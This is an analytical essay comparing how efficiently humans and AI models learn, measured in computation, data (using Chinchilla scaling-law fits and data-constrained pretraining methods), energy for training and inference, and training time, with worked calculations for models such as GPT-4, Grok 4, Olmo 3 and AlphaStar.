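A 2020 report on "biological anchors" by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy made this kind of calculation well known. It forecast when developers would be able to afford to train AI that could transform the economy. One of its reference points, the lifetime anchor, was the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, which Cotra put at about 10^24 FLOP. She gave it little weight compared with anchors based on how much training large neural networks seem to need.

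Carlsmith estimates how much computation it would take to run a system that can already do what a brain does. Training such a system could take much more. He gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

The distinction between training and running is less sharp for a brain, which learns while it runs. Carlsmith's range is meant to cover learning, so a program that started with everything a newborn's brain contains and then changed as a brain does would need no separate training phase. Twenty years at 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, might then be enough to produce an adult mind. But nobody knows how to write that program or has shown that any other program could do the same with that much computation.

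Developers have already used far more computation than the central lifetime total with the methods they know. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 33 times that total, to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Yet GPT-4 could not do everything an educated adult can. Either the brain's rate is well above 10^15 FLOP/s, or the brain learns more from the same amount of computation, or twenty years of text and practice was the wrong experience to give a machine.

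Byrnes's guess that AGI will need only a thousandth of the training computation of 2022 depends on the second explanation. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that year, and a thousandth of its total is 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s over twenty years. That rate is near the bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, so his estimates don't rule out Byrnes's guess. But they give it little support, because Carlsmith assumes the availability of the software that Byrnes expects someone to discover.

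## How data can be traded for computation

A learner can make up for scarce data by doing more computation. It can use a larger network, read the same text several times, or practise on material it generates itself, as EfficientZero V2 does when it simulates moves. One developer may need half as much text as another only because it trains a bigger network, so the amount of data used is a poor measure of a learning method unless the amount of computation is also reported.

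### The Chinchilla law

The best-known formula for this exchange comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

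N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the network's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from finite data.

The name comes from Chinchilla, a model the team built to test its conclusions. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters of an earlier model, Gopher, but was trained on nearly five times as much text, using about the same amount of computation. It did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

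Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the original constants fitted them badly. The original team confirmed that this was because its fitting software had stopped too early. The 2022 paper had also rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone increases the data term by about 13% for a typical corpus.

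| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| a | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| b | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

For a model of Chinchilla's size, the first set implies an optimal ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter. The corrected set implies about 20, which is the ratio the team used.

### How far data can fall

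Training takes about 6ND operations, so on a fixed budget a developer who doubles N must halve D. The best split is the point where a small percentage increase in N lowers the network term by exactly as much as the matching cut in D raises the data term:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

At this compute-optimal point, the network term is b/a times the data term, and the two add up to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. Now let N grow without limit. The network term vanishes, so the data term can grow to fill the whole sum without raising the loss. Dividing the data by k multiplies the data term by k^b, which gives the largest possible reduction:

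k = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

Even an infinitely large network would need at least about an eighth of the data. The data can shrink by a factor of at most 1.840^3.51, or 8.5, with the original constants, and 2.052^2.73, or 7.1, with the corrected ones. Two fits to other collections of text fall in the same range. The exponents in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) give 7.1, and those in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) give 8.5.

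For smaller reductions, the network has to grow by a factor of

[(b/a) ÷ (1 + b/a − k^b)]^(1/a)

and the computation grows by that factor divided by k, since the larger network reads less text.

| Data cut to | Network growth, original constants | Computation, original constants | Network growth, corrected constants | Computation, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 2.4 times | 1.2 times | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |
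| One quarter | 13 times | 3.1 times | 17 times | 4.3 times |
| One sixth | 104 times | 17 times | 450 times | 75 times |
| One eighth | 16,000 times | 2,000 times | Impossible | Impossible |

Halving the data takes little extra computation, but the amount required rises steeply near the limit, where it also becomes very sensitive to the constants. Rounding the original exponents to 0.34 and 0.28 reduces the computation required for the last step from 2,000 times as much to about 1,500 times.

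A developer who uses a quarter of the data and four times the computation may therefore not have found a better learning method. To show that a method is better, the developer has to reach the same loss with less of one resource and no more of the other, or trade one for the other at a better rate than the table gives.

### The brain as a very large network

The human brain has perhaps 150 trillion synapses, and frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters, according to a guess in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is 30 times as large as these models. It also gets very little text, since evolution could add synapses more easily than it could lengthen childhood by decades. Perhaps people need so little data simply because their brains are so big.

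Calculations support Patel's objection that a larger model can reduce the data needed only by a factor of about ten, not thousands. If a model with 5 trillion parameters is trained on 20 trillion tokens, a brain-sized model with 150 trillion parameters would need about 7 trillion tokens to reach the same loss with the corrected constants, or 10 trillion with the original ones. A person's 200 million words are about 300 million tokens, so the larger model would still need more than 20,000 times as much language as a person.

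The calculation also works in the other direction. With the corrected constants, a network of 150 trillion parameters trained on 300 million tokens would have a loss of 3.48. A compute-optimal model smaller than GPT-2-small, with 83 million parameters and 2.1 billion training tokens, would have the same loss. An educated adult can do many things that no model of that size can.

Patel's factor of ten depends on starting from a compute-optimal model, and many developers don't. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that developers now train on as many as 2,000 tokens per parameter to get small models that take little compute to run. Under the scaling law, an infinitely large network could match the loss of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens using about 80 times less data with the original constants, or 175 times less with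 the corrected ones. These factors are far above ten, mostly because the small model needed so much text to make up for its size, but they are still short of thousands.

How many parameters a synapse is worth matters little. The limit assumes infinitely many parameters, so counting each synapse as a thousand parameters cannot raise it. If a thousand synapses were equivalent to one parameter, the predicted loss of the brain-sized network would rise only from 3.48 to 3.53, because nearly all of its avoidable loss comes from the shortage of data.

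A more serious problem is how far these calculations extrapolate the law. The brain has about 9,000 times as many synapses as the largest network in the original experiments had parameters, and a person gets a seventeenth of the smallest amount of text used in them. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse the further it is extrapolated to larger computation budgets. Besiroglu and colleagues left five training runs out of their main fit. All five had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar budgets. A person gets about two tokens per million synapses. If ordinary training fails in the same way at that extreme, the law underestimates the brain-sized network's loss, which strengthens Patel's case.

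The constants also depend on the training method. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the same formula to models that learn by filling in hidden words anywhere in a passage. The exponents are similar, but the best split between model size and data uses 2.2 to 6.7 times more data than Chinchilla's. The brain presumably uses another method, which could shift the constants toward less data.

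Finally, the law compares networks with equal loss, but people don't acquire their skills by reaching low loss. They are worse than language models at predicting the next token, yet they reason and write well. The human advantage, a factor of thousands or more, therefore can't be measured on the law's curve. The law does support Patel's narrower conclusion that enlarging today's models and training them in the same way won't make them as data-efficient as people, but it can't show how much a change of method would achieve.

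### Fixed text and unlimited computation

Several groups have begun to look for ways to replace data with computation by fixing the amount of text and letting computation grow. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of web text, close to the amount of language a person encounters by adulthood. The usual approach soon failed because models that were trained on the text too many times, or had too many parameters, began to memorise it, and their loss on new text rose.

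The team's first remedy was much stronger weight decay, a rule that keeps pulling parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one. Loss then fell steadily as the network grew:

loss = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43, with N in billions

By this formula, a model with 1.4 billion parameters is within 0.04 of what an infinitely large one would achieve, so adding another 100 trillion parameters would barely improve it.

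Training several networks separately and averaging their predictions worked better than using a single network. The team estimates that infinitely many infinitely large networks would reach a loss of 3.17, compared with 3.75 for the usual approach, which would need 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17. Better weight decay and a single infinitely large network account for a factor of 2.29 of that difference. These figures are extrapolations, but the best group the team trained, five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched the usual approach trained on 3.75 times as much text. If each network was trained on the text 16 times, as the team's rule for such groups implies, the five used 80 times as much computation as one such network trained on it once.

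The final learner doesn't have to be as large as a group of networks. A single network with 300 million parameters kept 83% of the improvement from a group of eight networks of that size when it was trained on a mixture of the original text and text the group had generated. Even a network that learned from text generated by just one earlier network of its own size outperformed that earlier network.

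Kim and colleagues report a larger data saving, a factor of 17.5, when an existing model is trained further on mathematics. Eight networks trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6% on average, against 39.2% for one trained on 73 billion. But the single network used another team's default settings. Updating the parameters after smaller batches of text was enough to raise the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, so some of the saving comes from better tuning.

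Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that the Chinchilla formula fails under these conditions. The formula adds separate terms for network size and data, so it predicts that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for any size of network. In their experiments, with up to 1.4 billion parameters and 400 million unique tokens, a shortage of text raised the loss more for larger networks, which makes size a poorer substitute for data than the formula suggests. They proposed a formula in which the scarcer resource acts as a bottleneck. It predicted the losses of models not used to fit it with about a fifth of the Chinchilla formula's error.

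The same team also trained networks to predict the next token from both ordinary passages and passages with random words hidden. This had the same effect as training on about 1.3 times as much text, but it required an extra pass through the network for every batch.

Qin and colleagues measured the value of repeated text by counting each repeated token as a fraction of a fresh one. They found that the total value of repetition levels off as the network rereads the text. At 20 tokens per parameter, their fitted formula implies that repetition can be worth at most as much as fresh text 14 times the length of the original for a network with 30 million parameters, 4 times for one with 600 million and, by extrapolation, 2 times for one with 3 billion. Larger networks seem to learn most of what they can from a text in fewer readings.

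Paraphrases follow a similar pattern with different constants. For a network the size of a brain, trained on as many words as a person encounters, unlimited repetition would by the formula be worth 21 times the original text, and unlimited paraphrasing about 3,000 times. Neither number is credible, since the largest network in the experiments had 600 million parameters. But they show that the limit of 7 or 8 applies only to making the network bigger, and that nobody knows the limit for other uses of computation. A fair count of data would also have to include the 11 trillion tokens used to train the model that wrote the paraphrases.

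### Making new text from old

Two methods avoid that hidden supply of data by training the model that writes the new text on the same limited corpus as the model that learns from it. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first look for pairs of related documents in the corpus, such as a scientific paper and a program based on it. They train a model to write the second document when given the first. That model then writes new documents based on the whole corpus. For example, given a customer's notes on coffee houses in San Diego, it wrote an essay on espresso machines. A fresh model then trains on the old and new text together.

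Three models with 3 billion parameters each processed 200 billion tokens in training. The first went through 10 billion tokens of real text 20 times and answered 47.7% of test questions correctly. The second trained on 200 billion tokens of text without repetition and scored 5.5 points higher than the first. The third trained on the first model's 10 billion tokens plus 75 billion generated ones and scored 2.3 points higher than the first, which is 42% of the second model's gain. If scores rise with the logarithm of the amount of data, adding the generated text was equivalent to having 20^0.42, or about 3.5, times as much real text.

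In a larger experiment, the method captured 48% of the improvement. The comparison model there had only 482 billion different tokens, just under 10 times the method's 50 billion, so by the same conversion the method was worth about 3 times as much text. Both experiments match computation only for the final training runs. Reading the source documents and writing 75 billion tokens would add about 25% to the computation of the smaller run, and the model that writes them has already been trained on the same corpus. In the smaller experiment, 15% of the generated documents contained factual errors, compared with 2% of real ones.

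In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) count the computation used to generate synthetic text. For a model with N parameters, reading and writing each take about 2N operations per token, so rewriting takes about 4N operations per token and training on the result takes another 6N. Starting with 5 billion tokens, the team trained one model, had it rewrite the text as tutorials, tables, lists of questions and mathematical explanations, and trained a second model of the same size on a mixture of the original and rewritten text. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the second model beat the best result from the original text alone. At 3 billion parameters, repeating the original text began to harm performance after three readings.

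These methods all use more computation to learn from less data. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) reduced the need for both by first training the network on something other than language. They generated patterns on a grid of 12 by 12 cells, where each cell repeatedly changes its state according to its neighbours. Every pattern followed a different, randomly chosen rule, so the network could predict the next step only by working out the rule from the earlier ones. It trained on 164 million tokens of these patterns before training on any text.

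A model with 3 billion parameters then needed 1.6 times fewer tokens, counting the patterns, to reach the same loss as a model trained on text alone. Because the models were the same size, computation fell by the same factor. The patterns also worked better as a first stage than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. They contain no facts about the world, so the network must have gained something like a tendency to find rules. Evolution could have given the brain a compact advantage of the same kind. The effect on reasoning was modest. With 32 attempts at each school mathematics problem, a smaller model's success rate rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

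If the largest of these savings could be multiplied (5.2 for groups of networks, 1.3 for hidden words, 3.5 for bootstrapped text and 1.6 for grid patterns), the combined saving would be about 38-fold. The real figure would probably be lower, because several of the methods prevent the same memorisation, and the factor of 5.2 already assumes infinitely large networks. A 38-fold saving would close most of the 63-fold gap between a frontier model and the thousand specialists imagined earlier, but would only reduce a 100,000-fold gap to about 2,600-fold.

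## Counting energy

A brain runs on about as much power as a dim light bulb, so people often cite energy to argue that humans learn more efficiently than machines. The result differs greatly depending on whether the comparison covers learning skills, doing a piece of work afterwards, or performing a single operation. xAI used tens of thousands of times as much energy to train Grok 4 as a brain uses in twenty years. But a language model serving many users at once can use less energy to produce a word than a speaker's brain does. Nobody knows how many operations the brain performs, so its energy use per operation is unknown.

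Only training energy measures learning efficiency. Energy per word and energy per operation describe how cheaply a person or a model runs.

### Energy to train

A 20-watt brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours (MWh) in twenty years. *More than MACs* counts the whole body instead, at about 100 watts, because people learn partly by moving around and gathering information. That gives 17.5 MWh, though the true figure is slightly lower because 100 watts is an adult's rate and children use less.

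For Grok 4, Epoch AI starts from an estimate that xAI used 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each of which draws at most 700 watts. Other hardware, such as the switches that connect the chips, multiplies the power by 2.03. Cooling and electrical losses multiply it by another 1.2. The average draw during training is typically about three-quarters of the maximum:

246 million hours × 700 watts × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh)

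This is about 88,000 times the brain's total and 18,000 times the body's.

The chip-hours are the weakest part of the estimate, because Epoch AI inferred them from xAI's vague public statements. The overheads are better supported. In an analysis of newer Nvidia systems, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.53 for other parts of the server, 1.14 for equipment outside it, and 1.4 for cooling and losses. The product is 2.44, the same as 2.03 × 1.2. The chips therefore use about 40% of a data centre's power, so a comparison that counts only their electricity understates the machine's total by more than half.

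The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, puts Grok 4's carbon emissions at 72,816 tons, less than half of Epoch AI's 154,000. At the 0.49 kilograms per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI assumes for gas power, 72,816 tons corresponds to about 149 GWh, which would reduce the ratio to the brain from 88,000 to 42,000. But the lower emissions figure could also come from assuming cleaner electricity.

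The machine's total includes the energy for cooling the chips, but the human total leaves out the energy for producing the person's food. If growing, processing, transporting and cooking food takes ten times the energy the food contains, that would add 175 MWh to the body's 17.5 MWh. The true multiple depends on the diet and the country. A broader count would include each person's share of all the energy a country uses, including transport, heating and industry. By the national figures Epoch AI uses, that share is about 81 MWh a year in the United States.

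| What counts for the person | Energy in twenty years | Grok 4 ÷ person |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | 3.5 MWh | 88,000 |
| Whole body | 17.5 MWh | 18,000 |
| Body plus food production, at the assumed multiple | 193 MWh | 1,600 |
| All energy use per American | 1,620 MWh | 190 |

The national figure includes the fuel that power stations burn, but Grok 4's 310 GWh is electricity. If xAI's gas turbines converted 40% of their fuel's energy into electricity, the last ratio would be about 480.

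The person still uses less energy in every row, but the ratio depends a lot on what one includes. Most of the energy in the last row keeps people warm, fed and mobile, and they would use it even if they learned nothing. A comparison that includes it should also include the energy used to build xAI's chips and data centre. The brain and body totals are more useful for comparing ways of learning, because they cover the equipment that does the learning and the fuel it runs on.

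Adjusting for the breadth of the model's knowledge changes the comparison more than the choice between counting the brain's energy and the whole body's. The brains of the thousand specialists imagined earlier would together use 5.3 GWh over thirty years. Grok 4's training used 59 times as much energy, though it took only about half as much computation as those brains would perform at the central estimate of the brain's speed.

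### Measurements from Olmo 3

Few developers publish energy measurements, but the Allen Institute for AI did for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, recorded the power of each chip more than once a second. During pretraining, the H100 chips drew an average of 620 to 649 watts each, or about 90% of their maximum.

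These measurements are a check on Epoch AI's method. Pretraining the larger model took 1.05 million chip-hours and, by Morrison and colleagues' calculation, 1.42 GWh. The formula for Grok 4 gives 1.34 GWh for the same number of chip-hours, 6% lower. However, Morrison and colleagues measured only the chips and took their factor of 1.74 for other computing hardware from Epoch AI, so the agreement can't confirm the overheads. It also can't confirm how many chip-hours xAI used.

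| Training | Energy | Ratio to brain | Ratio to body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, standard version | 0.32 GWh | 91 | 18 |
| Olmo 3 32B, reasoning version | 1.6 GWh | 460 | 92 |
| All Olmo 3 models, including experiments | 12.3 GWh | 3,500 | 700 |
| Grok 4, final run only | 310 GWh | 88,000 | 18,000 |

The ratio for a small model is about a thousand times lower than that for Grok 4, so a claim about the energy needed to train "an AI" means little unless the reader knows which AI and what it can do. The number of parameters alone doesn't determine the energy. *More than MACs* equates 25 years of human life, or 22 MWh at 100 watts, with training a model of 10 billion parameters. The smaller Olmo 3 model has fewer parameters, but pretraining it took 14 times as much energy because the team used 6 trillion tokens.

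The final runs for all the Olmo 3 models used 1.95 GWh, less than a sixth of the project's total. Experiments and failed runs used about 8.3 GWh, and generating synthetic text used about 2 GWh. If xAI's final run was the same share of its project, developing Grok 4 took nearly 2,000 GWh. That share is plausible, since *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that final runs account for less than a quarter of research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

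Whether to count the experiments depends on the starting point. A comparison that starts at birth should leave them out, as it leaves out evolution. But the models' total should include the energy used to write the synthetic text, because the models learned from that text.

The energy used in reinforcement learning should be measured separately because the chips are used unevenly. For the Olmo 3 reasoning models, one group of chips generated attempts and drew about 600 watts per chip. Another group updated the parameters but spent three-quarters of its time waiting for attempts to arrive, and drew only 130 to 220 watts per chip. Assuming the usual three-quarters of maximum power for the second group would more than double its estimated energy use. The error would matter little for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, since all the training that set it apart from the standard version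 used only 6% of its total energy. It could matter much more for a developer that does more reinforcement learning.

### Energy per word

The comparison that most favours machines comes from Wilkie Olin-Ammentorp of Argonne National Laboratory, who wrote *More than MACs*. People speak at about 200 words a minute, so the brain's energy per word is:

20 joules per second × 60 seconds ÷ 200 words = 6 joules per word

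Most speech falls between 100 and 300 words a minute, which gives 12 to 4 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp compared this with published measurements of 12 language models on Nvidia chips, counting two tokens per word, and found that the models used less energy per word.

Later measurements support this result. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 46 models. One of them, Qwen 3 32B, used 0.151 joules per token in ordinary conversation on an Nvidia B200 chip. At two tokens per word, that is 0.3 joules per word, a twentieth of the speaker's figure. Counting the whole data centre multiplies the chip's energy by 2.44, giving about 0.74 joules per word. The person still uses eight times as much, or about 40 times as much counting the whole body.

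The average of 6 joules per word includes everything a speaker's brain does, such as processing sights and sounds and keeping the body alive. Olin-Ammentorp includes all of this because a person can't switch it off. Toyoizumi and colleagues point out that the brain's power changes little with what it is doing. The extra energy a person uses to speak is therefore probably far less than 6 joules per word. The average is the right figure for someone whose job is talking, but it overstates the energy a remark adds for someone who would have been awake anyway.

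Speaking is also faster than careful writing. Someone who writes 500 words an hour uses 144 joules of brain energy per word, 24 times as much as a speaker. Comparing energy per word is therefore fair only if the words took similar thought and are equally good.

### Serving many users at once

The language model's low energy per word depends on sharing. To write each token, a chip must read the model's parameters from memory, and moving all that data takes a lot of energy. If many users are waiting for their next token, the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. Engineers call this batching. Some data can't be shared, because each user's conversation has its own history, which the model consults for every new token. Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, treat the two parts separately:

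data read per token = size of the parameters ÷ number of users + size of one user's history

If the parameters take up 64 gigabytes and each user's history takes up 1, the chip reads 65 gigabytes per token with one user. With 128 users, it reads 64/128 + 1 = 1.5 gigabytes per token, most of it history. Niu and colleagues calculate the energy per token from a constant, the amounts of parameter and history data, and the time each token takes. They fitted this formula separately to each combination of model and hardware. Given how long new runs took, it predicted their average energy to within 3.73% of the measurements.

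Sharing a server among many requests greatly reduces the energy used per token. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches could cut it by a factor of three to five. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) compared a busy server of eight H100s with the same server handling one request at a time. Handling one request at a time took 6.6 times as much energy per token on average, because the server's output fell by a factor of 11 while its power fell by a factor of only 1.5.

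When handling one request at a time, the models used 9.8 to 33 joules per token, or 20 to 66 joules per word. That is 3 to 11 times the 6 joules per word that a speaker uses, even without counting energy used by the rest of the data centre. A smaller model on a single chip would use less energy, but the result shows that a machine can lose its energy advantage when it serves only one user.

The brain works without sharing, perhaps partly because of its memory. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses store between 59 and 590 terabytes, at least 200 times as much as the largest of 170 AI processors he surveyed. The brain also uses each synapse in place, so it doesn't have to move its "parameters" to a separate processor.

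The energy figure for a batch shared among many users is appropriate for a chatbot with millions of customers, while the single-user figure applies to a robot that has to react on its own, without a data centre. Each user also waits longer for the next token as the batch grows.

### Long reasoning

Models use much more energy when they reason at length before answering. Chung and colleagues measured an average of 184 joules per response in conversation and 4,625 joules when models reasoned through problems, 25 times as much. The reasoning responses were about ten times longer, and each token took about two and a half times as much energy. In Qwen 3 32B, for example, reasoning took up so much memory that the chip could serve only 128 users at once instead of 512, which doubled the energy per token from 0.151 to 0.312 joules.

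The factor of 25 reflects both the use of reasoning and the greater difficulty of the problems compared with the conversations. Yang and Armour isolated the effect of reasoning by giving models the same questions with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average over 44 comparisons, and the median score rose by 4.5 points out of 100. In eight cases the score fell, partly because models reached the answer length limit before finishing.

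A brain running at 20 watts uses 4,625 joules in just under four minutes. If a problem takes a person longer than that, the model may use less energy even when it reasons. Including the energy used by the rest of the data centre raises the threshold to about nine minutes.

A mathematics competition allows a closer comparison because people and models answer the same kind of question. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination gives contestants three hours for 15 problems, and a brain uses 60 watt-hours in that time. A contestant who solves all 15 uses 4 watt-hours per correct answer, and one who solves five uses 12. Among models that scored at least 80%, Yang and Armour measured between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours per correct answer for the chips alone. Including data-centre overheads raises the range to about 3.7 to 120. At those figures, the most efficient model uses roughly as much energy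 per correct answer as a contestant who solves every problem, and the least efficient uses about ten times as much as one who solves five.

That range also shows why token counts are a poor substitute for energy measurements. Yang and Armour tested 86 models on seven sets of questions. In 18 to 24% of comparisons between two configurations, the one that wrote fewer tokens used more energy. Two models that wrote nearly the same number of tokens, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-E2B, differed by a factor of 23 in energy. Energy per token can also change within a single task. In runs with long answers, the last tokens took 2 to 4.9 times as much energy as the first ones, because the growing histories filled the chips' memory and the chips could serve fewer users at once.

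Estimates for commercial chatbots vary widely as well. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A brain uses that much in 108 seconds. Stanford HAI reports an estimate that one of DeepSeek's models uses 23 watt-hours to read a prompt of about 1,000 tokens and write an answer of the same length. A brain would take 70 minutes to use that much.

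### Energy per operation

To compare operations, Olin-Ammentorp treats one spike arriving at one synapse as equivalent to one multiplication in a neural network. He assumes that neurons fire 0.7 times a second on average and that the brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses:

0.7 × (10^14 to 10^15) ÷ 20 watts = 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At 700 watts, that is 2.8 trillion operations per joule. But chip makers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, while Olin-Ammentorp counts a synapse's response to a spike as one. By his definition, the H100 performs about 1.4 trillion operations per joule, between 4% and 40% of the brain's figure.

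Other estimates of the brain's speed give very different results. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) assumes 10^15 to 10^17 operations a second, or 50 trillion to 5,000 trillion operations per joule. Carlsmith's mechanistic range extends lower, to 10^13 operations a second.

| System | Trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|
| Brain at 10^13 operations a second | 0.5 |
| Brain, Olin-Ammentorp's estimate | 3.5–35 |
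| Brain at 10^15 operations a second | 50 |
| Brain at 10^17 operations a second | 5,000 |
| H100 chip, 8-bit peak | 2.8 |
| B200 chip, 16-bit peak | 4 |
| R200 chip (2026), 4-bit peak | 25 |
| Grok 4's training, whole data centre | 0.45 |

Every row for the brain uses 20 watts, so the ten-thousandfold spread comes entirely from disagreement about what the brain computes. Energy per operation is therefore no better known than the number of operations. The peak figures for the B200 and R200, which come from Sharma, include multiplications by zero that the chip skips, and 4-bit arithmetic is less precise than 16-bit. Real training also falls well below these peaks, as Grok 4's 0.45 trillion shows, because the chips are not fully used and the rest of the data centre draws power too.

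Olin-Ammentorp expects chips to catch up with the brain over the next decade. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts hardware improvement at about 40% a year. At that rate, starting from the H100's level, chips would cover his range in three to ten years, which fits his forecast. They would take about 24 years to reach Sharma's highest figure.

Training energy avoids this problem because it requires no estimate of the brain's operations. The energy ratio for Grok 4 is the ratio of computation multiplied by the brain's advantage in operations per joule:

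| Brain's rate (FLOP/s) | Grok 4's computation ÷ brain's | Brain's operations per joule ÷ Grok 4's | Energy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 79,000 | 1.1 | 88,000 |
| 10^15 | 790 | 110 | 88,000 |
| 10^17 | 8 | 11,000 | 88,000 |

A higher estimate of the brain's speed makes Grok 4's training look less wasteful in computation and its hardware more wasteful in energy, by the same factor. Uncertainty about the brain's speed therefore affects the explanation for the energy gap but not its size. If the brain performs 10^13 operations a second, nearly all of the gap comes from the amount of computation in training, and chips would have to be more efficient than the brain to close it. If the brain performs 10^17, most of the gap comes from the hardware.

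## Counting time and money

Machines compare best with people when training is measured in calendar time. A training run can also be measured in machine time, which is the total hours that all its chips operate, or in simulated time, which is the total experience inside all the games or virtual worlds that the software simulates. One run can last weeks in calendar time, decades in machine time and thousands of years in simulated time.

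*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes the two stages in which Google's DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, which add up to roughly 18 years of play at about ten minutes each. After this stage, it was better than 84% of ranked human players.

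Twelve programs then spent 44 days in a league, playing against one another and against saved copies of their earlier selves. Three were the main players, one for each of the game's factions, and the other nine looked for weaknesses to exploit. Each program learned from about 50,000 steps a second, but the software used every recorded step twice, so only about 25,000 were new. A step covered 0.369 seconds of play on average:

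12 programs × 25,000 steps per second × 0.369 seconds × 3.8 million seconds ≈ 4.2 × 10^11 seconds ≈ 13,300 years

| What one counts | AlphaStar's league training |
|---|---|
| Calendar time | 44 days |
| Machine time, on 384 chips | 46 chip-years |
| Simulated play | 13,300 years |

A professional player who reached a level similar to AlphaStar's by practising eight hours a day for five years would have played for 14,600 hours, or 1.7 years non-stop. AlphaStar needed about 8,000 times as much play, but only a fortieth of the calendar time.

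The first ratio includes the play of all twelve programs but leaves out the hours of the professional's practice partners. Counting only the program that learned a single faction, whose share is about 1,100 years, lowers the ratio to 660. The ratio also depends on the skill level chosen. After 27 days, or about 8,200 years of play, AlphaStar was in the top 0.5% of players. The remaining 5,100 years took it into the top 0.2%.

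### Learning in parallel

AlphaStar fitted so much play into 44 days by playing many matches at once. Each of the league's 12 programs had 16,000 matches running, for a total of 192,000. At normal speed, these would produce 23,100 years of play in 44 days. The estimate of 13,300 years implies that the average match ran at a little over half the normal speed.

All of a program's matches used copies of the same network. The copies sent their results to a central set of chips, which adjusted the parameters, and the copies collected the new parameters every ten seconds. A lesson from one match could therefore improve play in the other 15,999 almost at once. A thousand students can also practise at the same time, but they have to share what they learn by talking, writing or demonstrating, which is far slower than copying parameters.

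Language models learn in parallel too. Each update to the large K2 model used about 34 million tokens, roughly as much language as a person encounters in three years by Patel's count. Thousands of chips can each process part of that text and combine their corrections. But the 450,000 updates had to happen one after another, because each started from the parameters the previous one produced. Adding chips therefore shortens a training run only up to a point.

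Grok 4's training took an estimated 246 million chip-hours, or about 28,000 chip-years. That would take 103 days on 100,000 chips running constantly, or 51 days on 200,000. The total computation would be the same in both cases, as would the cost at a fixed hourly rate per chip.

Chip-hours are useful for estimating computation, energy and cost. Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, averaged over its chip-hours, is about 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, a little over half the central estimate for a brain. But a faster chip would do the same work in fewer chip-hours without making the learning more efficient. Dividing 28,000 chip-years by a person's twenty years also gives a meaningless ratio, because a chip-year is not a year of experience.

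### Why training runs last months

Developers who trained for years on less hardware would fall behind those who started later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year. Together, these gains make a dollar spent on training about 4.05 times as effective after a year's wait.

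Imagine a developer with a fixed release date who must choose when to start. Starting earlier gives the run more time but commits it to older chips and methods. If the run lasts L years, then:

useful training ∝ L × 4.05^(−L)

Useful training is largest when the run length L = 1/ln(4.05) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's median estimate of the longest worthwhile run. A run that started 18 months before the release date would yield about 30% less useful training than an 8.6-month run.

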